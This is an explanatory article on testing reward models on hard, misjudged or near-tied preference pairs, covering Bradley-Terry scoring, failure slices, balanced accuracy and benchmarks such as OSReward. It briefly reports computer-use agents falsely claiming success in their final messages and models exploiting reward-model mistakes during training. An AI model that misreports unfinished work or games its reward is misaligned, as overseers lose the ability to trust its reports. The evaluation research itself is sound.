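# Testing reward models on the pairs they misjudge or nearly tie

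## Reward models and how they are scored on pairs of answers

A reward model takes a prompt and one candidate answer and outputs a single number meant to reflect how good, or how preferred, that answer is. Developers of language models build reward models because many qualities they want, such as helpfulness, have no formula that a computer could check, while people can usually tell which of two answers they like better. To test a reward model, researchers usually take pairs of answers that people have already compared and count how often the model gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. Failure-slice analysis repeats this count on only the pairs that a particular model orders wrongly or scores almost equally.

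### What the scores are for

Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a language model learns from a reward based on people's judgements. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this method to produce InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the reward that grows as the language model's output probabilities move away from their starting values. Without some constraint like this, training tends to produce answers that score well because of the reward model's mistakes.

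Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the result that this kind of training aims at. For a prompt x and an answer y, the ideal trained model gives y the probability

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward, β is the weight of the penalty, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Divide this expression for an answer A by the same expression for an answer B, and Z(x) cancels. Training multiplies the starting odds of A against B by exp((r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / β). Real training only approximates this ideal, but the formula makes plain that the language model learns from differences between scores, and that the size of a difference matters as well as its sign.

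Best-of-n selection is simpler and involves no further training. A language model writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The gaps between scores and the order of the lower-ranked answers don't affect the result.

### Learning a score from comparisons

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label marking which is preferred. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking supplied between 6 and 36 pairs.

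Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer is often incorrect and merely better than the alternative. Many labelling interfaces let people grade how strongly they prefer one answer to the other. Some scales have a middle option for a tie, while those with an even number of steps force a choice. Developers commonly reduce the grade to a yes-or-no label before training, which removes the distinction between a slight preference and an overwhelming one.

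To turn such labels into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden quality score and that the probability of a person preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. The score gap is the logarithm of the odds that a person will prefer A.

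Training adjusts the reward model until the labels it has seen become as probable as possible under this formula. For one pair, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, other))

and the training algorithm minimises its average over all pairs. The loss is close to zero when the preferred answer scores far higher, equals log 2 (about 0.69) when the scores are equal, and grows roughly in step with the gap when the order is wrong. Its slope is also informative. A small increase in the score gap lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − σ(gap), which is near zero for a pair that the model already orders confidently, one half for an exact tie and close to one for a confident mistake. Ordinary training thus already puts most of its effort into pairs that the model gets wrong or barely gets right.

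Nothing in this procedure fixes the level of the scores. Suppose someone adds a constant c(x) to every score for a prompt x, with a different constant for each prompt if they like. For any two answers to that prompt,

(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

so every predicted preference, and with it the loss, stays exactly as it was. A score of 2 on one prompt and a score of 1 on another do not show that the first answer is better. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point for themselves, and shifted their reward model so that answers written by their contractors averaged 0.

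This freedom does no harm in reinforcement learning under the formula above or in best-of-n, because both depend on comparisons within a prompt. It matters a good deal when developers use a reward model to filter a pool of training data drawn from many prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) scored four answers to each of 378 prompts and kept the top 30 percent of the whole pool. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of some separately generated answers to the same prompt. The subtraction cannot change the order of any two answers to one prompt, so both sets of scores would do equally well on a test made of such pairs. Yet for all six of the main reward models they tested, the subtraction lowered the average human helpfulness rating of the selected answers, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

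Real preferences need not fit the Bradley-Terry model. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can reproduce their choices, so every reward model must contradict at least one of the three majorities. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that in such cases training finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the real ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. Even the best available fit then gets some pairs wrong, and errors on pairs that rarely appear in the data worsen the fit least.

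### Margins, accuracy and six invented pairs

The margin of a preference pair is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other. It is the same gap that appears in the loss, and it is negative when the model orders the pair wrongly. The other measures all start from it:

- Aggregate accuracy is the share of all test pairs with a positive margin.
- A misclassified pair is one whose margin is negative, so that the model contradicts the label.
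- A near-tie is a pair whose two scores differ by less than a chosen threshold, whichever way the model leans.

The table applies these definitions to six invented pairs, each from a different prompt, with a near-tie threshold of 0.5. The probability column gives the Bradley-Terry probability of the labeled preference.

| Pair | Preferred answer | Other answer | Margin | Probability | Loss | Result |
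|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 0.94 | 0.07 | Correct |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | Correct |
| 3 | −1.4 | −2.4 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 | Correct |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.64 | Correct, near-tie |
| 5 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.43 | 0.85 | Misclassified, near-tie |
| 6 | −1.1 | 1.3 | −2.4 | 0.08 | 2.49 | Misclassified |

Four of the six margins are positive, so aggregate accuracy is 4/6, or 67 percent. Pairs 5 and 6 are misclassified. Pairs 4 and 5 are near-ties, so pair 5 belongs to both groups. Both scores in pair 3 are negative, which doesn't matter because only the margin between them counts.

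The model barely gets pair 4 right and is confidently wrong on pair 6, and accuracy and loss respond differently to changes in these pairs. Lowering the margin of pair 4 by 0.2 reduces accuracy from 67 to 50 percent but raises the average loss only from 0.76 to 0.78. Raising the margin of pair 6 from −2.4 to −0.1 is a far bigger change in the model, yet accuracy stays at 67 percent. Pair 6 accounts for more than half of the total loss in the table, which makes the average loss worse than the 0.69 of a model that gives every answer the same score.

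Accuracy has nonetheless become the usual main measure. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) credits RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, with formalising it, and *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test built from legal questions, uses it as the primary measure. Small differences in how accuracy is defined matter for close pairs. *IdeaReward* (2026), which tests the scoring of research ideas, gives half a point when two scores are equal, so a model that gives everything the same score gets 50 percent, the same as guessing. Under the plain definition it would get zero. *RMGAP* (2026) adds a stricter best-of-N accuracy, which counts an item as correct only if the preferred answer scores higher than every alternative to its prompt.

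Even a very good reward model will fall short of 100 percent accuracy, because people disagree about which answer is better. The contractors who labelled training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. To test their reward models, the researchers divided the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the held-out labellers with 69.6 percent accuracy, and those of the labellers used in training with 72.4 percent. A negative margin shows only that the model's scores conflict with the label. The model may be wrong, or another careful reader might have preferred the other answer.

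### Inferring a reward from behaviour

A reward can also be learned from behaviour instead of comparisons. Given what an agent does, inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make those actions sensible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem and its central difficulty, which is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since no action is then better than another. This is called non-identifiability. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put it informally: there can be several different reasons for doing the same thing. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that some ambiguity remains even with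 unlimited demonstrations or comparisons. They add that it is harmless whenever all the rewards that fit would lead to the same result in the use at hand. For example, the free constant for each prompt is harmless in best-of-n but harmful when filtering a pool. Researchers have recently applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models. *IR³* (2026), for instance, uses it to reconstruct the objective that a model picked up in alignment training.

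If many rewards fit the data, the pairs that best tell them apart are those a reward model misclassifies or scores almost equally, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning from Failures*, an inverse reinforcement learning study. In the table, these are pairs 4, 5 and 6. The model that produced the scores gets one of these three right, compared with four of the six overall, but the three were selected using its own scores. What can researchers learn about a reward model by testing it only on the pairs it gets wrong or nearly ties, and how much does choosing pairs this way distort the result?

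## How one accuracy figure hides failures on hard comparisons

Aggregate accuracy counts every test pair equally, so it depends on which kinds of pair are common in the test. If most pairs are easy, a reward model can do badly on the hard ones and still get a high score.

### Accuracy as a weighted average

Sort the test pairs into groups that don't overlap, such as easy and hard. If group g contains a share w_g of all pairs, and the model orders a fraction A_g of that group correctly, then aggregate accuracy is

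A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w_kA_k

where the shares add up to one. When the model changes on group g alone, the total changes by

ΔA = w_g · ΔA_g

If a group makes up 5 percent of the pairs, a ten-point gain in accuracy on that group raises aggregate accuracy by half a point, or five pairs in a test of 1,000. An accuracy near 87 percent, measured on 1,000 randomly drawn pairs, typically varies by about one point from one draw to the next, so someone who saw only the total could easily attribute the gain to chance. Measuring the group separately makes the gain visible but doesn't settle whether it is real, because an accuracy measured on only 50 pairs can vary by about seven points between draws.

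The next table shows two invented models on a test of 1,000 pairs.

| Group | Pairs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 98% (784 correct) | 95% (760 correct) |
| Hard | 200 | 45% (90 correct) | 57% (114 correct) |
| All | 1,000 | 87.4% (874 correct) | 87.4% (874 correct) |

Model B gets 24 fewer easy pairs right than Model A but 24 more hard ones, so the two have the same overall accuracy. On the hard pairs, Model A does worse than random guessing.

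The tie also depends on the mix of pairs. Model A would lead by 95.4 percent to 93.1 if 5 percent of the pairs were hard, but Model B would lead by 76 percent to 71.5 if half were. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* defines agreement with human preferences as a property of a model, a scoring rule and a particular mix of pairs taken together. In its results on the RewardBench subsets, models tended to agree with the labels more on code than on adversarial questions, refusals and safety.

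Overall accuracy sets some limits on accuracy within a group. A model with 87.4 percent accuracy has ordered 126 of the 1,000 pairs wrongly. Its accuracy on the 200 hard pairs could range from 37 percent, if all 126 errors are among them, to 100 percent, if none are. In a group of fewer than 126 pairs, accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, because the model could have got every pair wrong.

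Real reward models show similar gaps. *Position* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, computes overall accuracy as an average weighted by the number of pairs in each task. The three models it tested ordered 72 to 77 percent of pairs correctly on simple tasks, such as picking up and putting down an object. On more complex tasks, their accuracy was close to chance.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, report a case very like the invented one. They trained reward models in several ways on the same human preferences and tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark with easy, normal and hard pairs. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, the hard pairs are those where the worse answer is the longer or more heavily formatted one. Two of the models, both built from the language model Llama-3.1-8B, had nearly the same total:

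| Training method | Easy | Normal | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margins | 90.8% | 70.1% | 36.3% | 65.7% |
| Learned thresholds | 79.8% | 66.8% | 48.7% | 65.1% |

Each group counts for a third of the total, so losses on the other two hide a 12.4-point lead on hard pairs. It is less clear how far to trust that lead, because Afsharrad and colleagues give a second set of RM-Bench results in an appendix for the threshold method with the same base model and training data. The total is almost unchanged at 65.4 percent, but accuracy on hard pairs is about seven points lower, at 41.8 percent. *Open Rubric System* (2026) likewise found that some reward models score above 90 percent on RM-Bench's easy pairs and below 50 percent on its hard ones.

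### A hard set for judges of computer use

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) compares the accuracy of 27 models on a full test with their accuracy on its hard part. The models judge single attempts instead of pairs of answers. Each test item records an AI agent trying to carry out an instruction on a website, a phone or a desktop computer. The judge, a general-purpose model that can read images and text, receives the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions, and answers "success" or "fail". Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the human label. These verdicts have no margin, but the weighted sum works in the same way.

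Three people independently labelled each of 1,128 runs and agreed unanimously on 75 percent of them. Two senior reviewers discussed and settled the remaining 282. The reviewers also discarded 109 runs with quality problems. Of the 1,019 runs left, 440 had succeeded and 579 had failed.

The hard set, OSReward-Hard, contains 284 of these runs, which reviewers selected from 373 candidates. According to the appendix, they corrected 18 wrong labels and returned 89 candidates to the full set, either because the disagreement did not reflect real difficulty or to keep the planned mix of platforms and outcomes. Most candidates were runs that the annotators had disagreed about, though at least 91 must have come from elsewhere, since the annotators disagreed on only 282 runs in all. A failure slice differs in that one model's scores determine which pairs it includes.

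All 27 judges scored 20 to 43 points lower on the hard set. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, fell from 89.7 to 69.7 percent, and the mean fell from 84 to 52 percent.

The hard set makes up 28 percent of the full set, so the weighted sum gives each judge's accuracy on the other 735 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 scores about 97 percent on those runs, and roughly four-fifths of its errors are in the hard set. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 score almost the same on the full set, at 87.4 and 87.1 percent. On the hard set they score 58.1 and 63.0 percent, and on the rest about 98.7 and 96.4 percent. As in the invented example, GPT-5's advantage on the easier runs offsets its weakness on the hard ones.

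Models don't always score much lower on a subset labeled hard. *MedPRMBench* (2026) tests models that check the individual steps of medical reasoning, and its hard subset contains 700 cases that a set of rules gave low severity scores. Nine leading models averaged only 1.5 points lower on this subset than on the whole benchmark, and one scored no lower.

### Why always answering "fail" ties with the best judge

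Sun and colleagues put more failures into the hard set to test how easily judges mistake a failed run for a successful one. About 70 percent of its runs failed, compared with 57 percent of the full set. They warn that this makes raw accuracy misleading. The published figures imply 198 failed runs and 86 successful ones. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 138 of the failures and 60 of the successes correctly, for a total of 198. A program that always answered "fail" would also get 198 right.

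Balanced accuracy removes this effect by giving the two classes equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of successful runs accepted + share of failed runs rejected)

The program that always answers "fail" has a balanced accuracy of (0 + 100)/2 = 50 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 69.8 percent of the successes and rejected 69.7 percent of the failures, for a balanced accuracy of 69.7 percent. The table gives hard-set results for several judges.

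| Judge | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.0% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 30.2% | 77.3% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 90.7% | 45.5% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 58.1% | 43.0% | 64.6% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.1% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 50.2% |
| Always "fail" | 69.7% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |

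GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 have the same raw accuracy, but GPT-5.2 achieves it by rejecting most runs, including most of the successful ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has lower raw accuracy than both but much higher balanced accuracy, which gives successful and failed runs equal weight. Averaged over the 27 judges, balanced accuracy falls from 85 percent on the full set to 60 percent on the hard set. This 25-point drop is smaller than the 32-point drop in raw accuracy, but still large.

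Gains on the hard set also shrink when measured by balanced accuracy. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) tested a system that inspects a recording step by step instead of judging it in one go. Using Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the system beat a single-pass judge built on the same model by 13 points in raw accuracy, 70.4 percent to 57.4, but by only 3.5 points in balanced accuracy. With the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, its raw accuracy reached 73.1 percent, above the 69.7 percent of Claude Opus 4.8 in the earlier study, but its balanced accuracy of 69.2 percent was no better.

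Accuracy can be similarly misleading for preference pairs, even though they have no success and fail classes, whenever a crude rule fits most of the labels. If people preferred the longer answer in 70 percent of the pairs in a hard set, a model that always favoured the longer answer would score 70 percent. Its score would fall to 50 percent if accuracy were calculated separately for pairs where people preferred the longer answer and pairs where they preferred the shorter one, then averaged.

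Looking at the two classes separately also shows which mistakes the judges make. In OSReward, the main mistake is accepting a task that the agent left unfinished. This accounts for two-thirds of all errors across the judges and at least 48 percent of each judge's errors. Often the agent falsely claims success in its last message, and the judges seem to rely heavily on such messages. When the researchers removed the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average and 22.7 percent of verdicts changed. Showing different screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point.

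The new screenshots changed 5 to 7 percent of the individual verdicts, but overall accuracy barely moved because about as many went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Asking the same judge again with some randomness in its output changed 6 to 9 percent. These changes hardly affect a benchmark average, but they matter more in training, where each verdict serves as the reward for one particular run.

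Which of two judges is better can depend on how hard the items are. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people record themselves carrying out pairs of closely related instructions, then swapped the instructions to create failures that look like finished work. They sorted the items into a hard and a simple set according to how often three models judged them correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, working as an agent with tools for looking through the recording, was the best judge on the hard set, with a balanced accuracy of 80.9 percent. It leaned towards rejection, rejecting 90 percent of the failures but accepting only 71.8 percent of the successes. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.0 percent on the hard set and 94.6 percent on the simple one, where it was two points ahead of GPT-5.5.

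Balanced accuracy averages a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures, so it can hide opposite patterns of error. On the same hard set, Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools scored 77.7 percent and the open model Qwen 3.6 27B without tools scored 77.6 percent. Gemini accepted 65.6 percent of the successes and rejected 89.7 percent of the failures, while Qwen accepted 93.8 percent and rejected 61.5 percent. Using Gemini to select successful runs for training would discard about a third of them, while using Qwen would keep nearly all of them but also let in almost two in five of the failures. Lù and colleagues point out that balanced accuracy doesn't account for how serious each mistake is, which depends on what the judge is used for.

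### The size of the errors

Breaking accuracy down by group shows where a reward model fails but not how badly, because a narrow miss and a confident mistake still count the same. In March 2026, Afsharrad and colleagues compared the sizes of two reward models' errors on RewardBench. Both models started from Llama-3.1-8B and were trained on HelpSteer2, a collection of answer pairs that people had graded on a seven-step scale from −3 ("significantly worse") to +3 ("significantly better").

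The first model used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and ignored the strength of each preference. The second also learned a set of thresholds that divide the possible score gaps into seven bands, one for each grade. It gives a grade the probability

P(grade) = σ(upper threshold − gap) − σ(lower threshold − gap)

where the two thresholds are the edges of that grade's band. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a larger gap in the right direction always helps. Here a pair that people graded "slightly better" adds to the loss if the gap is too large as well as if it is too small, so the model has a reason to keep its scores close together when the answers are close in quality.

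The first model ordered 433 test pairs wrongly and the second 282, a reduction of 35 percent. Among the wrongly ordered pairs, the average score gap in favour of the wrong answer fell by 87 percent, from 3.827 to 0.501. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 3.827 corresponds to a probability of only 2 percent for the human preference. The first model's largest errors reached about 20, while none of the second model's exceeded about 2.5.

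The fall of 87 percent probably overstates the improvement, because the two models may use different scales. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten leaves every pair in the same order but makes every error ten times as large. Once a model orders its training pairs correctly, stretching its scores this way also lowers the Bradley-Terry loss. The threshold method penalizes large thresholds, and Afsharrad and colleagues show that this penalty also keeps scores small. In a version trained on a related dataset, preferred answers in the evaluation data settled at scores of around 0 to 2 and the others at around −1 to −2. Even a model with poor judgement could hardly make errors of 20 on so narrow a scale. Dividing each model's average error by its average margin on correctly ordered pairs would give a fairer comparison.

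Another of their experiments partly answers this objection. They took three finished reward models, trained with other losses, and fitted thresholds to each one's scale. They then used every model to predict the human grades of 448 held-out pairs. The threshold method was off by 1.06 grades on average, and the best of the other three by 1.73. So even after allowing for scale, its score gaps carry more information about the strength of a preference. But the three did not include the plain Bradley-Terry model from the error comparison, so it is still unknown how much of the 87 percent is real.

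The average size of errors can also mislead when reported without the number of errors. In the six-pair table of the previous section, the two wrong pairs have margins of −0.3 and −2.4, so the average error is 1.35. Lowering the margin of pair 4 from 0.1 to −0.1 adds a third, very small error, which reduces the average to 0.93 even though the model is now worse. Afsharrad and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting both the number of errors and their average size, both of which fell.

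## How a failure slice is built

Building a failure slice takes a set of labelled preference pairs and one reference model, whose scores decide which pairs count as hard. The pairs should be new to the reference model and to every candidate model, because a model can memorise the labels of its training pairs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Score both answers in every pair with the reference model and compute the margin.
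2. Choose a threshold γ.
3. Keep the pairs whose margin is at most γ. These form the slice.
4. Score the slice with every candidate model and count the pairs that each one orders correctly.

The reference model's scores matter only for choosing the pairs. In step 4, each candidate is right or wrong according to its own margins. Researchers should fix the threshold before they see any candidate's results, so that they can't try several values and report the one that makes a favoured model look best.

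### Confidently right, nearly tied and confidently wrong

The threshold divides the pairs into three regions. The last column applies a threshold of 0.5 to the six invented pairs from the first section.

| Region | Margin | In the slice? | Invented pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently right | Above γ | No | 1, 2, 3 |
| Near-tie | Between −γ and γ | Yes | 4, 5 |
| Confidently wrong | Below −γ | Yes | 6 |

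The one-sided rule "margin at most γ" captures both near-ties and confident errors. A two-sided rule, which keeps every pair whose scores differ by less than γ, would find pairs 4 and 5 but miss pair 6, the model's worst mistake. However, the two-sided rule needs no labels, because the size of the gap is the same whichever answer people prefer. Researchers could use it to find near-ties among unlabelled answers and send those to annotators.

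Patel and colleagues apply the one-sided rule while a reward model is still learning, with a threshold that changes during training. Where each answer also has its own label, such as toxic or harmless, they add a rule that flags any answer whose score has the wrong sign. Suppose the less preferred answer in pair 1, which scores 0.4 against 3.1, is toxic. Its score is positive, so the pair counts as a failure despite its margin of 2.7. Subtracting 1 from both scores would make the pair pass without changing its margin. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores, so the sign rule makes sense only if researchers set that point in some other way.

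The three regions also differ in how reliable their labels are. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same human comparisons of chatbot answers, changing only the order of the data, and averaged the ten margins for each pair. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average, even though the models were trained on those labels. The researchers then had GPT-4 relabel a separate set of pairs. Its labels matched the originals for 16.4 percent of the 500 pairs with the lowest average margins, 54.4 percent of those near zero and 95.6 percent of the 500 with the highest. In one training pair with an average margin of almost zero, someone asks for help with a running routine, and both answers only ask what kind of running or programme the person has in mind.

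Wang and colleagues also trained new reward models on one tenth of the data at a time. Models trained on either of the two tenths with the lowest margins did worse than guessing on the validation pairs, and models trained on either of the next two did about as well as guessing. Flipping the labels in the lowest two tenths improved the results, which suggests that many of those labels were wrong.

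GPT-4 may share some preferences with the reward models, so its verdict could exaggerate the number of wrong labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a more evenly split verdict from human reviewers. When one earlier reward model would have flipped a label, reviewers agreed with the model 57 percent of the time. They agreed with a second model 61 percent of the time, and with a filter that combined two reward models 92 percent. A slice drawn from data like this would contain many wrong labels, and people would need to recheck them before anyone treated the pairs as the model's mistakes.

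A single margin also measures a pair at only one point in training. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, instead tracked each pair's loss over all of training. Some pairs kept a high loss and low accuracy throughout, while on others the loss swung widely and the model's ordering was close to random. When the researchers read the second group, they found some pairs whose responses people also struggle to tell apart.

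### Why a threshold of 0.5 means nothing by itself

Reward models use very different scales. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of eight answers to a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. The scores from one reward model, Skywork V1, span more than 20 points, while those from another, ArmoRM, all lie between 0.031 and 0.084. With a threshold of 0.5, every pair of these answers would be a near-tie for ArmoRM, including the pairs it orders correctly, and the slice would include the whole test. Viswanathan and colleagues used a tolerance of 3 for Skywork V1 and 0.008 for ArmoRM to decide which gaps were too small to count on this prompt.

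Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, avoid the problem by never comparing margins between models. Someone who wants slices from several reference models needs a rule that adapts to each scale, and there are three common choices:

- **Fixed share.** Sort the pairs by margin and keep the lowest 20 percent, or some other share.
- **Normalised gap.** Divide each margin by the range of scores that the model gives to a larger set of answers to the same prompt. Viswanathan and colleagues treat a gap below 10 percent of the range as a tie. *DARC* (2026), which combines several reward models, instead subtracts the average score for the prompt and divides by the standard deviation.
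- **Predicted probability.** Convert the margin into a Bradley-Terry probability and keep the pairs near one half, for example between 0.40 and 0.60.

The table applies these rules to ten invented pairs. It omits four pairs with margins of 1.0 or more, which none of the rules selects. The normalised rule here is one-sided, so it keeps any pair whose margin is at most 10 percent of the range.

| Pair | Margin | Range for the prompt | Margin ÷ range | Probability | Rules that select it |
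|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.4 | 6.0 | −0.40 | 0.08 | Share, normalised |
| B | −1.2 | 2.0 | −0.60 | 0.23 | Share, normalised |
| C | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.60 | 0.43 | Normalised, probability |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.52 | Probability |
| E | 0.3 | 5.0 | 0.06 | 0.57 | Normalised, probability |
| F | 0.6 | 8.0 | 0.08 | 0.65 | Normalised |

No pair satisfies all three rules. The fixed share depends only on the order of the margins, so multiplying every score by ten leaves the selection unchanged. Its weakness is that the mix of errors and correctly ordered pairs it selects varies with the model's accuracy. For a model with 95 percent accuracy, the lowest 20 percent contains every error plus three times as many correctly ordered pairs. For a model with 70 percent accuracy, it contains only errors and leaves out a third of the model's errors. Patel and colleagues' algorithm can also take a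 fixed number of the lowest-margin pairs, and *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses a fixed share of 10 percent to choose training data.

Multiplying every score by ten also leaves the normalised gap unchanged. This measure selects pair F, where the margin of 0.6 is small relative to the range of 8, but not pair D, where the margin of 0.1 is a quarter of the range. But it requires more than two answers per prompt. With only two, the range equals the size of the gap, so every normalised margin is 1 or −1.

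The probability rule is equivalent to a threshold on the raw margin. A probability between 0.40 and 0.60 corresponds to a margin between −0.41 and 0.41, and multiplying the scores by ten would leave none of the pairs in that range. The rule works across models only when their probabilities are accurate, meaning that people choose an answer about 60 percent of the time when the model gives it a probability of 0.60. Researchers can check this on separate labelled pairs and divide all of a model's scores by the constant that makes the probabilities fit best. The rule also misses the confident errors A and B because it excludes probabilities below 0.40. Keeping every pair whose labelled preference has a probability of at most 0.60 would include them.

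A fixed share is probably the best default for comparing several reference models, since it needs neither extra answers nor accurate probabilities. With a fixed share, readers also need to know how many of the selected pairs are errors and how many are near-ties.

### Hard pairs from other sources

A failure slice is hard for its reference model because it is built from pairs that the model misjudges or nearly ties. Researchers can also find hard pairs without using that model's scores, and what they find depends on the method.

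One option is to use the errors of other models. *OffsetBias* (2024), a set of pairs written to expose known biases, dropped every pair that two AI judges both got right. *VL-RewardBench* (2024), a test for models that judge answers about images, used a stricter rule. It looked for pairs that all of its small models consistently misjudged, and people then checked them. The choice of rule greatly affects how many pairs are kept. If two models each err on 20 percent of pairs, independently of each other, at least one is wrong on 36 percent but both are wrong on only 4 percent. Errors that several models share are more likely to reflect a general difficulty, or a wrong label, than a quirk of one model. For the same reason, this method misses any weakness peculiar to the model that researchers want to test.

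Another option is to build a crude predictor that uses only surface cues, such as length and formatting, and keep the pairs it gets wrong, where the cues point to the worse answer. This works only if the cues have some predictive power. A predictor built on useless features would be wrong on a random half of the pairs, and that half would be no harder than the rest. *UNMASK* (2026) searched for predictive cues in RewardBench 2, a newer version of the RewardBench benchmark. In the safety subset, an apologetic refusal predicted the label every time it appeared, but in the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features was a significant predictor. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), classifiers limited to style features never exceeded 65 percent accuracy, so many of their errors would be random. The method also misses pairs whose content makes them difficult if the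 surface cues happen to favour the right answer.

Selecting pairs on which annotators disagreed yields pairs that people consider close or contested. Sun and colleagues drew most of OSReward-Hard from runs on which their annotators disagreed. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the causes of disagreement in preference data into ten categories and attributes most cases to vague requests or differences of taste in style, rather than careless labelling. A low score on such pairs may therefore be weak evidence of a model's quality. This method also excludes pairs that everyone finds easy, even though errors on those pairs are a model's clearest mistakes.

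Test designers can also write difficult pairs on purpose. This lets them control the source of the difficulty, but the pairs may not be hard for every model. In RM-Bench, for example, length and formatting make the hard pairs hard. *Patterning in Practice* reports that when researchers retrained a reward model with a correction for length alone, its accuracy on the hard pairs rose from 42.0 to 72.0 percent, while its accuracy on the easy pairs fell from 87.6 to 46.3 percent. This was a single run, but changes in these directions would be expected if the model had switched from favouring long answers to favouring short ones.

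Test designers can also misjudge which questions reward models will get wrong. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested five reward models on ETHICS, a set of moral questions with a normal and a hard version. None lost more than 3.3 points of accuracy on the hard version. But on one type of question, where the better answer is the more pleasant of two situations, all five were close to chance in both versions. A failure slice would have included many of these pairs from both versions.

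### Choosing pairs on which two models disagree

When the aim is to compare two reward models, the pairs on which they disagree are the ones that can separate them. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, turned this idea into a tournament among ten reward models. In each run they took 1,000 prompts, which an AI had rewritten to make them more varied and complex, and collected answers to each from five language models. They then rescaled each reward model's scores so that its lowest score over the whole collection became 0 and its highest became 1. For reward models A and B and answers 1 and 2, the discrepancy is

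D = |(s_A(1) − s_A(2)) − (s_B(1) − s_B(2))|

where s stands for a rescaled score. If A favours answer 1 by 0.4 and B favours answer 2 by 0.3, D is 0.7. Luo and colleagues kept the ten pairs of answers with the largest discrepancy for each of the 45 possible match-ups, 450 in all. Judging every pair of answers in the pool would have taken 10,000 comparisons.

These pairs had no human labels, so Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judged which answer was better, with no option to call a tie. A reward model won a point only if it agreed with the judge and its opponent did not. A Bradley-Terry model then used these points to rank the reward models. To check the judge, three researchers voted on 200 of the pairs, and Claude matched their majority 94.5 percent of the time.

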